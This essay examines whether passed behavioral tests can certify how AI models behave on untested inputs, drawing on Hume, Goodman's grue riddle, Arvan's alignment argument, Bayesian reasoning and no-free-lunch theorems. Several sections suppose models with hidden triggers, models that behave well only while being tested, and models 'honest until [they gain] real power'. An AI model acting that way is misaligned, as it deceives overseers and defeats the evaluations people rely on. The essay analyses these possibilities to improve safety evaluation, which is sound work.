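# Can tests certify how an AI model behaves on untested inputs? Induction, projectibility and the no-free-lunch theorems

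## Why do passed tests not settle how a model behaves on other inputs?

A behavioral evaluation judges an AI model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, for example to see whether it refuses requests for help with a weapon, and publish the results as part of their case that the model is safe enough to use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat these results as their main empirical basis for oversight.

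Tests cover a finite list of inputs, and users will give the model others. Going from the tested inputs to the rest is an inductive inference, which means an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It always needs an inductive assumption, a claim about the world that the test results do not contain. Without one, the results have no bearing on untested inputs. For example, we might assume that the tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts users will send, or that the model responds similarly to similar prompts.

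### What an evaluation measures

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce an answer, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token according to them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The model's weights, the numbers used in the calculation, are set in training and stay the same during ordinary use. A given version of a model is therefore a fixed function from an input text to a probability distribution over output texts.

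"Input" here means everything the model receives, which is usually more than what the user typed, such as the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two runs of the same visible request can differ because some of this material has changed, or because the servers did the arithmetic slightly differently.

To evaluate a model, testers choose a set of inputs, sample one or more outputs for each, grade every output as acceptable or not (by hand, with a program, or with a second model as judge), and report the share that passed or failed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, shows how to calculate the uncertainty in that share. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). For example, a hypothetical model that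 scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 64.2% to 66.8%.

That interval estimates the average score over a larger population of questions, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". It relies on the assumption that the 5,000 questions were drawn at random from that population. This assumption is inductive, and the 5,000 scores cannot confirm it.

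A single output does not even settle how a model behaves on the input that produced it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When they took one output per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. An automated judge graded the outputs, and even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce some false hits over 10,000 outputs. Such errors probably do not explain most of the rise, because the same procedure flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, another of the models. If the judge errs about equally often on every model, its errors account for at most about that share of requests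 for Llama.

More sampling closes this gap, and Angell and colleagues offer a way to close it with far fewer samples. But extra samples do not show how the model behaves on inputs the evaluator never tried.

### How small a share of inputs a test covers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts exactly 20 tokens long, about the length of a sentence. A test set of 10,000 prompts covers 10⁻⁹⁶ of them. A machine that tested a trillion prompts a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁷² of the total. Many real inputs are also much longer than 20 tokens.

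Most of those strings are gibberish, which matters mainly to attackers, who search for odd inputs that break a model's refusals. But even if only one string in 10⁵⁰ is a sensible request, that leaves 10⁵⁰ sensible requests. It is more useful to count only the prompts that people will actually send. At ten billion a day, users would send about 3.7 × 10¹³ prompts in ten years, or more than three billion for every prompt in the test set. For most practical purposes, the gap between the tested prompts and the ones people will send is the one that matters. Evaluators cannot close it by testing every prompt either, because they do not know in advance which prompts will come.

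So a test set has to stand in for the inputs it leaves out. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), testing every input is infeasible, so developers rely on benchmarks, the standard public test sets, as a "sufficiently representative set of examples". Any inference from tested to untested inputs depends on those examples being representative. A modest set might represent many other prompts if a model's behavior varied smoothly between similar prompts, but there is evidence that it often does not. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, refused a discriminatory request from a benchmark but did not consistently refuse the same kind of request in other wordings. That is one example, chosen to motivate a testing tool. Angell and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in the smaller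 models they tested, where ordinary rewording, with no intent to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Hume's dilemma

The classic argument that we cannot prove untested cases resemble tested ones comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry* of 1748. Hume's example is bread. The bread I ate before nourished me, and I expect that the next loaf, which looks the same, will nourish me too. The first statement is about past experience and the second goes beyond it, and Hume asked what argument leads from one to the other. Such an argument would need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.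 Hume recognized two kinds of argument that might establish this principle, and ruled out both.

A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. We can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes, or that something falls from the clouds that looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt. The same reasoning applies to models. If a function passes every test, changing its output on one untested prompt gives another function that also passes every test. No proof from the test results alone can rule out the altered function.

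The remaining option is to argue from experience that the principle will go on holding because it has held so far. Hume replied that every argument from experience already supposes that the future will resemble the past, so this one must be "going in a circle". Evaluators face the same problem when they defend a test by its record. "Earlier models that passed this test behaved well in use, so this one will" is sensible, but projecting from old models to a new one needs an assumption of the same type as the one it was meant to support.

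A model version has fixed weights, which removes Hume's worry that nature might change over time. But Hume also asked why experience should extend to "other objects", which for all we know "may be only in appearance similar", and untested prompts are other objects in this sense.

The second feature is that a developer has the model's complete weights and can compute its output distribution for any prompt, whereas Hume held that nature hides the inner powers of bread from us. Hume's argument therefore rules out a proof that starts from passed tests, but not one that starts from the weights. Computing every output would again mean going through 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, so a useful proof would have to use some structure in the weights that covers many prompts at once. Looking for such structure is no longer behavioral evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying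 the internal workings of models, makes the same distinction, stating that results on a finite test set do not guarantee which mechanism produced the behavior.

Hume still relied on induction in everyday life. "My practice, you say, refutes my doubts", he wrote, and answered that as an agent he was quite satisfied, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. Likewise, his argument gives an evaluator no reason to think that a given model will misbehave, but it does show that "it passed, so it is safe" is missing a premise. That premise has to be more specific than the general claim that nature is uniform, because some regularities extend to new cases and others do not. Henderson's example of one that does not is a person having been under 40 on every birthday so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened this problem in 1955 with the invented color word "grue",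 and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies his point to AI benchmarks.

### How philosophers have replied

Some replies try to reach the conclusion by reason alone. Immanuel Kant held that we have some substantive knowledge of the world, including of causation, prior to experience, because experience would be impossible without it. Armstrong, BonJour and Foster argue that the best explanation of an observed regularity is a law of nature, which also covers unobserved cases. Bayesians assign each hypothesis a prior probability and revise it in light of the evidence, which gives conclusions that are probable rather than certain. Donald Williams and David Stove argue that most large samples closely match the population they come from, so any given large sample probably does.

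Others respond to the charge that justifying induction is circular. Some accept the circularity because they think a rule of inference as basic as induction can be supported only by itself. Norton and Okasha deny that inductive inferences share a single premise, and hold that each rests on facts particular to its subject.

Other philosophers have replied by changing what a justification has to provide. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some principles need no argument because they are so fundamental that inquiry depends on them. P. F. Strawson held that proportioning belief to inductive evidence is what "reasonable" means. Karl Popper conceded Hume's point but claimed that science works without induction, by proposing bold conjectures and trying to refute them. Hans Reichenbach argued that if stable frequencies exist, induction will find them in the long run. Gerhard Schurz defends a strategy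 that weights prediction methods by their past success and, in the long run, does as well as the best method available to it.

Hardly any of these replies help an evaluator with 10,000 graded outputs, since most defend induction in general and leave open whether this particular inference is a good one. The exceptions are the replies that make clear what else has to be true. The Bayesian needs a prior, and Henderson notes that philosophers have largely given up looking for one that reason alone dictates. Critics of Williams and Stove's argument insist that it works only for a random sample. Its defenders answer that we may trust a sample as long as we have no reason to think it skewed, but we do have such a reason when testers wrote the prompts by hand to provoke bad behavior. On Norton's view, the evaluator should look for a fact about the domain, here language models or the one under test,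 that makes the pattern in the results worth extending.

Popper's view fits the claim that a model never produces a harmful output, since a single harmful output refutes that claim and no number of passed tests establishes it. But the view falls short as a guide to release decisions. Henderson reports the general objection that many incompatible hypotheses remain unrefuted at any time, and someone who has to act needs to know which of them the evidence favors.

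### Three things "certify" can mean

Whether tests can certify a model's behavior depends on the claim being certified. Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model's output on input *x* is unacceptable.

The strongest claim is a guarantee for every input. Realistically, this means that *p*(*x*) ≤ δ for every *x*, with δ very small. The bound can't be zero, because the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so under plain sampling the model could in principle produce any text.

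A weaker claim is a bound on a failure rate, which is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on one input drawn from a stated distribution *D*, or the average of *p*(*x*) over *D*. The bound has the form "at most ε, with 95% confidence", and it is meaningful only if *D* is specified. The two distributions that matter most are the test distribution, from which the evaluator draws the test inputs, and the deployment distribution, which describes the inputs the model receives in real use. Many benchmarks strictly speaking have no test distribution, because their makers picked the prompts by hand. Kaur adds that a harm rate depends on how the testers elicit the behavior, what they count as harm and how they sample, as well as on the model.

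A model can meet a very low bound on its failure rate and still violate a guarantee that it never fails. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless the prompt contains a particular run of three tokens, which always triggers harmful behavior. In a random 20-token prompt from the vocabulary above, the run can start at 18 positions and has a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ at each, so the failure rate is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is well below a bound of one in a trillion under the uniform distribution, and ten thousand random tests would have less than one chance in five billion of hitting the trigger. But if the trigger were a common phrase, or if it leaked and people typed it on purpose, the failure rate under the deployment distribution could be anything.

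Even a true bound on the failure rate over the deployment distribution has to be weighed against the volume of use. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure rate of one in a million, at a million queries a day, means one harmful output a day on average. Given the sampling assumptions, we can calculate how small a failure rate a run of passed tests supports.

The third meaning is that, given all the evidence, it is reasonable to expect the model to behave acceptably in a certain kind of use. People usually trust a bridge or a colleague in this way. The expectation may come without a number, and it can draw on evidence other than test scores.

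Each of these claims needs its own assumptions. The bound requires that the evaluator drew the tests at random from the stated distribution. To apply the bound to real use, the evaluator must also assume that this distribution matches real use. Kaur sets three minimum requirements for an inference from tests to deployment. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from sampling noise (statistical sufficiency), the test inputs must represent the deployment distribution (distributional validity), and passing must reflect a real safety property, not merely that the model has learned to pass (structural generalization). The third requirement matters most for an expectation about prompts unlike those in the test. Support for such an expectation might come from regularities in how failure rates behave in the tail, from a tendency of training to produce simple behavior, or from facts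 about the particular model. A guarantee needs stronger assumptions of this kind, because it has to hold on the worst input as well as on the typical one.

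## What does Goodman's riddle show about which behavior to project?

Even if we grant the Uniformity Principle, which Hume could not justify, we still need to know in which respects unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Goodman called extending a pattern from observed to unobserved cases "projecting" it. A pattern is projectible if it is reasonable to extend it, and his riddle is to explain what makes some patterns projectible and others not. An evaluator faces this problem whenever two descriptions of a model's behavior fit every test result but predict different behavior on the next prompt.

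Grammar cannot determine which behavior to project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) compares two claims that generalize from an instance in the same way. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

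Goodman invented "grue" to show that the problem also reaches generalizations about something as ordinary as color. Choose a future time *t*. An object is grue if either

- someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Suppose a gemologist examines 1,000 emeralds before *t* and finds that all of them are green. All of them are also grue, because each is green and she examined it before *t*. If a generalization gains support from its instances, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue. So the same 1,000 emeralds support both the prediction that the first new emerald examined after *t* will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

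"All emeralds are grue" means that the emeralds recorded in the notebook stay green and those still in the ground were blue all along, so no emerald changes color at *t*.

In the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) sees only two possible responses to the riddle. Either the argument about green emeralds is as bad as the one about grue emeralds, in which case induction is not rational, or the two arguments differ in some relevant way. Almost everyone looks for the difference, but it is surprisingly hard to find.

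### Why a ban on words that mention a time fails

An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a particular time. In 1947 Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, proposed a rule along these lines, which would allow induction with purely qualitative predicates like "green" but not with predicates whose definitions refer to particular times or places.

Goodman's answer uses a second invented word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would have to define our word "green" in terms of those two. To them, an object would be green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen. That definition is correct and mentions a time, so in their language "green" is the contrived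 word. The two languages are symmetrical in grammar and meaning, so a rule based only on definitions cannot favor ours.

A ban on terms that refer to particular times would also exclude useful concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* notes that "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" can play a legitimate part in induction. Calling the green hypothesis simpler doesn't help either. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents Goodman's reply that simplicity depends on the language too.

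There may still be a real asymmetry between "green" and "grue". The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that we can tell a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know the date. This is a reasonable ground for people to prefer "green", but a much weaker one for a language model, because dates and harmful requests both appear in its prompt as text and it can condition on one as easily as the other.

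Philosophers are still proposing solutions. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) cautions that solving the riddle for "grue" alone is not enough, because the riddle concerns which scientific models we may use for prediction in general. Similarly, if we found a good reason to ignore the possibility that an AI model has triggers tied to the calendar, we would still need reasons to ignore triggers tied to language, topic or length.

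### Entrenchment

Goodman did not think that Hume's original problem needed an answer. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we accept those rules because they agree with the deductions we accept in practice. He admitted that this is a circle but called it "a virtuous one". He thought that induction could be justified in the same way, but that it still lacked an accurate statement of its rules.

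Goodman's own rule relies on how often people have projected a predicate in the past. People have projected "green", and words that apply to the same things, far more often than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. Goodman then defined a hypothesis as projectible if it has some positive instances, no known counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. "All emeralds are grue" meets the first three conditions but fails the last.

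The main objection is that entrenchment describes our habits without giving any reason to expect them to succeed. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that the entrenchment of "green" could be a historical accident. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, we would expect blue emeralds under Goodman's rule. Goodman would probably reply that deduction has no deeper justification than agreement with practice either, but that is little help to someone who wants to know whether the next emerald will be green.

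The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to supply the missing reason by appealing to evolution. On his account, which Buckner summarizes, green things strike us as similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so our sense of similarity has some record of tracking what matters. Further evidence could defeat this reason, and it presupposes some scientific knowledge, but it gives more justification than habit alone.

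Neither answer helps much with language models. "Refuses harmful requests" is a well-entrenched description of people, but it is unclear how much of that history carries over to a machine. People have been describing chatbots for only a few years, and they have already learned that rewording a request can make a refusal disappear. So Goodman's own rule may increasingly favor a conditional description, such as "refuses harmful requests in familiar wordings". For newly coined descriptions of models, two conflicting hypotheses might well be equally entrenched. Goodman classes both as nonprojectible in that case, which leaves the evaluator without a prediction. Quine's answer has a similar gap, because humans evolved with no language models to learn about.

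### The riddle for a language model

Let *T* be a date after the end of testing, and consider two descriptions of one model:

- It refuses harmful requests.
- It refuses harmful requests until date *T*, and complies with them from then on.

If the model refuses all 10,000 harmful requests in a test that finishes before *T*, each refusal fits both descriptions. The descriptions differ only for requests that arrive later. Researchers have trained language models whose behavior depends on the date, so a model whose behavior changes at *T* is physically possible.

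Hume's argument already implied that some function passes every test and misbehaves elsewhere. Goodman's riddle also shows that if passed tests support a description merely by being instances of it, they support "behaves well on tested inputs and misbehaves elsewhere" exactly as much as "behaves well on all inputs." On that account of support, more tests of the same type cannot favor either description.

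Nobody can examine today an emerald that will first be found after *t*, but an evaluator can test a model today on a prompt that gives a later date. A model with fixed weights has no clock, so the date can affect its answer only through the input. A model that uses the plain date as its trigger would fail such a test.

This deals with one trigger but does not solve the general problem. Every test set has features that all its prompts share and some real prompts lack. Perhaps all the test prompts were under 500 words, or none gave the model access to a bank account. In the first case, "refuses harmful requests under 500 words" fits the results as well as "refuses harmful requests" does. An evaluator can vary any feature she thinks of, but the same problem remains for the features she does not think of.

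### Arvan's argument that testing cannot establish alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses the riddle to argue that AI alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values, is impossible to verify. His Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), condenses his longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*.

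1. People can give a language model an enormous number of prompts and place it in an enormous number of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite.
2. Researchers observe the model in a tiny subset of these situations. Some situations they cannot test at all. For example, no model has ever had real power over humanity, so no test covers how one would behave if it did.
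3. Take the function "tell humans the truth". Next to it is the function "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at exactly midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie". All the data up to that date fit both functions equally well.
4. The same construction works for any aligned function and any date. For each aligned function there are infinitely many misaligned, time-limited ones that fit the same evidence.
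5. So no amount of testing can establish that a model is aligned. The paper goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence we have.

Arvan's chosen date has passed, but any later date would work as well. He extends the argument to research on the inner workings of models, saying that this evidence, too, is limited to observed conditions. He calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large", which is too strong in the mathematical sense, because prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. A number like 10¹⁰⁰ is large enough for his argument.

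Steps 2 and 3 are correct, and they rule out a guarantee based on passed tests alone. Arvan's argument goes wrong when it moves from "fits the same evidence" to "cannot be reliably inferred", and from a count of functions to a probability.

### Gravity, bridges and people

If the argument worked, we could not trust gravity either. For any future date we pick, every observation so far fits the hypothesis that gravity will stop then. We also could not trust a bridge that passed its load tests, or a friend of thirty years. Since it is reasonable to rely on at least some of these things, a prediction is not unreliable merely because rival hypotheses also fit the evidence.

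Arvan's proposed remedy is open to the same objection. He thinks we can achieve adequately aligned AI behavior only the way we do among people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But our evidence that deterrence works is about the past, so it fits "deterrence works until *T*" equally well. If time-limited hypotheses like this one undermine safety tests, they also undermine the case for his remedy.

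This reply shows that something has gone wrong, but not where. Someone could also accept the conclusion and hold that we never have good reason to trust anything. Arvan does not hold that view, since he expects his proposed remedy to help.

### Equal fit and unequal probability

The faulty step becomes visible in Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities. Let *A* be the hypothesis that the model always refuses harmful requests, and *B* the hypothesis that it refuses them until *T*. Write *E* for the test results. Then

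P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)].

Both hypotheses imply that the model passes every test before *T*, so P(*E* | *A*) and P(*E* | *B*) are both 1 and the last factor is 1. Arvan is therefore right that the tests don't change the odds between *A* and *B*. But those odds need not have been even before testing.

An example shows what the tests do accomplish. Suppose that before testing we assign a probability of 50% to *A*, 1% to *B*, and 49% to the hypothesis that the model fails at random on 1% of harmful requests. The model then passes 1,000 tests.

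| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 50% | 1 | 98.0% |
| Fails on 1 request in 100 | 49% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| Refuses until *T* | 1% | 1 | 2.0% |

The tests nearly rule out the hypothesis that the model is unreliable, which raises the probability of *A* from 50% to 98%. This also doubles the probability of *B*, so *A* remains 50 times as probable as *B*. An evaluator who began with a low probability for date-dependent refusal can therefore be justifiably confident that the model will refuse next year, but the part of that confidence that concerns *T* came from the starting probabilities.

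### What "infinitely more" leaves out

Arvan could answer that the starting probability of 1% for *B* is far too low, since *B* is only one of infinitely many time-limited functions. But the number of hypotheses doesn't determine their total probability, which depends on the weight we assign to each (the probability measure). Suppose there is one time-limited hypothesis for each day after testing ends. We could give 0.5% to a switch on the first day, 0.25% to the second, and keep halving, so that all the hypotheses together have a probability of 1%. Another choice of weights would give them 99%. We cannot give every day the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1.

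Even the claim that misaligned functions are infinitely more numerous depends on what we count. The functions that stop refusing harmful requests on some date can be matched one to one, by date, with harmless functions that always refuse them but switch from American to British spelling on that date.

Counting favors Arvan's argument when the number of cases is finite. Suppose there are 100 untested harmful requests, each of which the model will either refuse or answer. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the model refuses every time in only one of them. But to turn this count into a probability, we have to treat all the patterns as equally likely. This is a uniform distribution over functions, and it amounts to assuming at the outset that tested cases are no guide to untested ones. The same assumption would also undermine our predictions about bread and bridges.

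So the disagreement is about how much probability to assign to conditional bad behavior before testing. Arvan's argument gives no evidence about this, because it uses no facts about how language models come to behave as they do.

### Why a model may be less like an emerald than a leaf

Such facts exist, and some of them favor Arvan's worry. We dismiss grue emeralds because we know roughly why emeralds are green. The color comes from the stone's chemistry, which has no connection with when anybody digs it up. Briggs (2015), in *The Problem Of Grue Isn't*, argues that the riddle rests on a confusion about causes, and he gives a case in which a rule like grue is the right one. Suppose a word means green before a certain date and red after it, and we apply it to a leaf in summer. If the date is well chosen, projecting that word gives the correct prediction and projecting "green" gives the wrong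 one, because leaves, unlike emeralds, have a cause that changes their color in autumn.

A trained model could be like the leaf. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs score well on the training inputs, but does not directly constrain its behavior on very different inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and that they will then generalize differently. They therefore consider standard testing insufficient to assure the safety of widely used general systems. Their position paper does not establish how often two models that pass the same safety tests would behave differently in ordinary use.

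Unlike emeralds and gravity, AI models also have developers who want them to behave conditionally. Developers train a model to refuse to explain how to poison someone but to explain what to do after a poisoning, and to follow one company's instructions in one product and another company's in the next. A system that has learned thousands of rules of the form "in this situation do this" could easily have learned one that nobody intended. Someone with access to training could also insert a trigger on purpose, and a model able to recognize tests might behave well only during them.

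These considerations justify giving conditional rules in models a higher starting probability than we give to emeralds being grue. They do not restore Arvan's conclusion, because they are empirical claims about training, which we can study further. They also make some conditions more plausible than others. A switch at an arbitrary midnight would be strange unless someone had put it there. "Honest until it has real power" is less strange, because training never includes real power and because we know people who behaved well until they got it. We trust people, but we also check them more closely when their circumstances change in ways that have corrupted others.

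This suggests looking for conditions with a plausible cause in how the model was made, and varying those conditions in the tests. The evaluator then has a short list of rival hypotheses instead of an infinite one, but the list depends on her knowledge of the causes.

### Features that only networks project

Her list will draw on concepts that come naturally to people, and a network may have learned others. Buckner raises this possibility with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network go wrong. In one case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another, a man wore specially patterned glasses, and face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

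In experiments published in 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images and found that these networks classified ordinary new photographs well. The result was evidence against many researchers' assumption that networks fooled by such images were reacting to noise, meaning accidental quirks of their training images. Networks trained on images with the fragile features removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Other research groups, some of them skeptical at first, replicated and extended the findings. So the features carry over to new cases, as a projected pattern should, even though people can't perceive them.

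This gives Goodman's imaginary speakers of grue a real counterpart. Quine could say that evolution fitted our sense of similarity to useful properties, but networks acquired theirs from training data. Buckner observes that Quine's argument never ruled out other projectible properties, and that Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity.

Suppose that some statistical pattern of wording, which no person would pick out or have a word for, nearly always accompanies harmful requests in the training data. A network could learn to refuse when the pattern is present. If the test prompts resemble the training prompts, "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses requests with the pattern" fit the results equally well, but a network that learned the second rule would answer a harmful request without the pattern. Something like this could explain the failures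 under rewording that Angell and colleagues found, though there are other possible explanations.

The evidence Buckner relies on comes from image classifiers of 2019 and earlier, and not all of it suggests that networks perceive images in an alien way. Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that had fooled networks and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people guessed right more often than chance. The networks' errors also come mainly from images designed to cause them, so networks and people may still agree well on ordinary photographs.

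A feature's usefulness for prediction does not make it trustworthy either. Buckner distinguishes artifacts from both signal and noise. Artifacts are useful for prediction but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is, but nothing in the scene looks like the flare. To work toward a theory of the artifacts that neural networks produce, he suggests tracing types of features to choices in the network's design, checking whether different methods find the same feature in the same data, and testing whether intervening on a feature has the expected effects. An evaluator could use the third approach by adding or removing a suspected feature while keeping the request equally harmful, to see whether the refusal depends on the harm or the feature.

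HLRS's *The strangest error*, an unsigned blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing center, objects that no theory would let us predict a network's artifacts without running it. Such a theory would need a justified general principle of induction, the post argues, and there is none if Goodman's riddle has no solution. That holds for a theory meant to cover every network and every artifact, but researchers have explained particular artifacts without solving the riddle. For example, when early image generators produced checkerboard patterns, researchers used their knowledge of how one operation in the network worked to trace the patterns to its step size and its interaction with the data. They then found a way to reduce the patterns.

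## Do the no-free-lunch theorems block the evaluation of model safety?

Arvan's argument failed at the step from a count of functions to a probability. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer made this kind of count exact by proving that if every possible problem gets equal weight, all methods of learning from data have the same average error on new cases. Their results and several later related ones are called no-free-lunch theorems.

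An evaluator uses test results to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. This is learning from data, so the theorems apply to her. They rule out an evaluation method that works for every possible model, but they don't show that tests are uninformative about the models developers build. That would follow only if all possible models were equally likely, which is false for language models.

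### Three mornings of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the result with a small example. Every morning for three days we get a bowl of oatmeal, and before eating it we predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only whether the earlier bowls were tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of seven situations (no data yet, T or N after one day, and TT, TN, NT or NN after two), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

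Two of them are enough to show the pattern. "Always tasty" predicts tasty every day, whatever the data. "Same as yesterday" predicts tasty on the first day and the previous day's outcome after that.

| History | Mistakes by "always tasty" | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
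| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others, and is always wrong in the remaining one. The other 126 methods have the same counts, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened yesterday.

To prove this, take any method and record whether its guess was right or wrong each day. We can work out the history from this record. We know the method's first guess, so the first entry shows what the oatmeal was like on day one. That outcome determines the second guess, so the second entry shows the second outcome, and the same goes for the third. Different histories therefore produce different records. Since there are eight histories and eight possible records, each record occurs exactly once. One record has no mistakes, three have one, three have two and one has three.

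If the eight histories are equally likely, every method makes 12 mistakes in 24 guesses on average, the same error rate as tossing a coin.

### Error on inputs outside the data

The original theorem concerns classification, where a learner sees some labeled examples and has to label new inputs. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal has three yes/no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not). That makes eight possible bowls, and the learner has tasted six of them. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever she predicts, she is right about both in one of the four cases, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case.

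Her *off-training-set error* is the probability that she mislabels an input drawn from *D*, the distribution that inputs come from, given that the input lies outside her sample. Most learning theory instead uses the error over all inputs, including those in her sample. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) objects that this usual measure mixes remembering the examples with generalizing from them. He regards off-training-set error as a tool for separating the two and doesn't claim that it is the one right measure.

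The Wolpert–Schaffer result is that any learning algorithm trained on fewer examples than there are possible inputs has an off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, averaged uniformly over all possible labelings. This also holds when an input's label is partly random, as with a model that sometimes answers a request safely and sometimes doesn't. The average is then over all possible values of the label probabilities.

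The two measures of error are often close. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound by Roos and colleagues for the case where inputs have *m* yes/no features and every input is equally likely. With *n* training examples, the expected difference between the measures is at most *n*/2ᵐ. For 40 features and a million examples, that is about one in a million. So the theorem's result doesn't come from an unusual definition of error.

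The no-free-lunch result does depend on both types of mistake being equally bad. An evaluator usually thinks it worse to call an unsafe input safe than to call a safe one unsafe, and some methods then do better on average than others. But if all possible behaviours on the untested inputs are weighted equally, the best method is to answer "unsafe" for every untested input, whatever the tests found, so this exception doesn't help her.

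### The evaluator as the learner

Suppose that 20 yes/no features, such as whether the request is in English and whether it mentions a weapon, describe everything relevant about an input to a model. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. For simplicity, suppose also that the model's behavior on each input is either safe or unsafe. In the theorem's terms, the evaluator is the learner, and the training data are her test results, not the text on which the developer trained the model.

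She tests 10,000 inputs and all of them are safe. That leaves 1,038,576 untested inputs, so 2¹⁰³⁸⁵⁷⁶ labelings agree with her results. For any one untested input, we can pair each of these labelings with the one that differs from it only on that input, so exactly half of them label the input safe. If all the labelings are equally likely, the probability that the next untested input is safe is 1/2.

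It was also 1/2 before she ran any tests. It would be 1/2 if all 10,000 results had been unsafe, or if she had tested every input except one.

### No method is valid for every model

The theorems still pose an obstacle if we give up the equal weighting. In their sense, an evaluation method is a rule that predicts behavior on untested inputs from test results alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject much of what people have read into the theorems, but they accept a version that involves no averaging. In that version, every such rule does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

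Suppose an evaluator predicts that a model is safe on all untested inputs whenever it passes every test. If the model is safe only on the tested inputs, she will be wrong about all the others. If she instead predicts that every untested input is unsafe, she will be right about that model but wrong about a harmless one. Every other rule also fails on some models, so she can't defend a protocol by its design alone. She also has to claim something about the models she will use it on.

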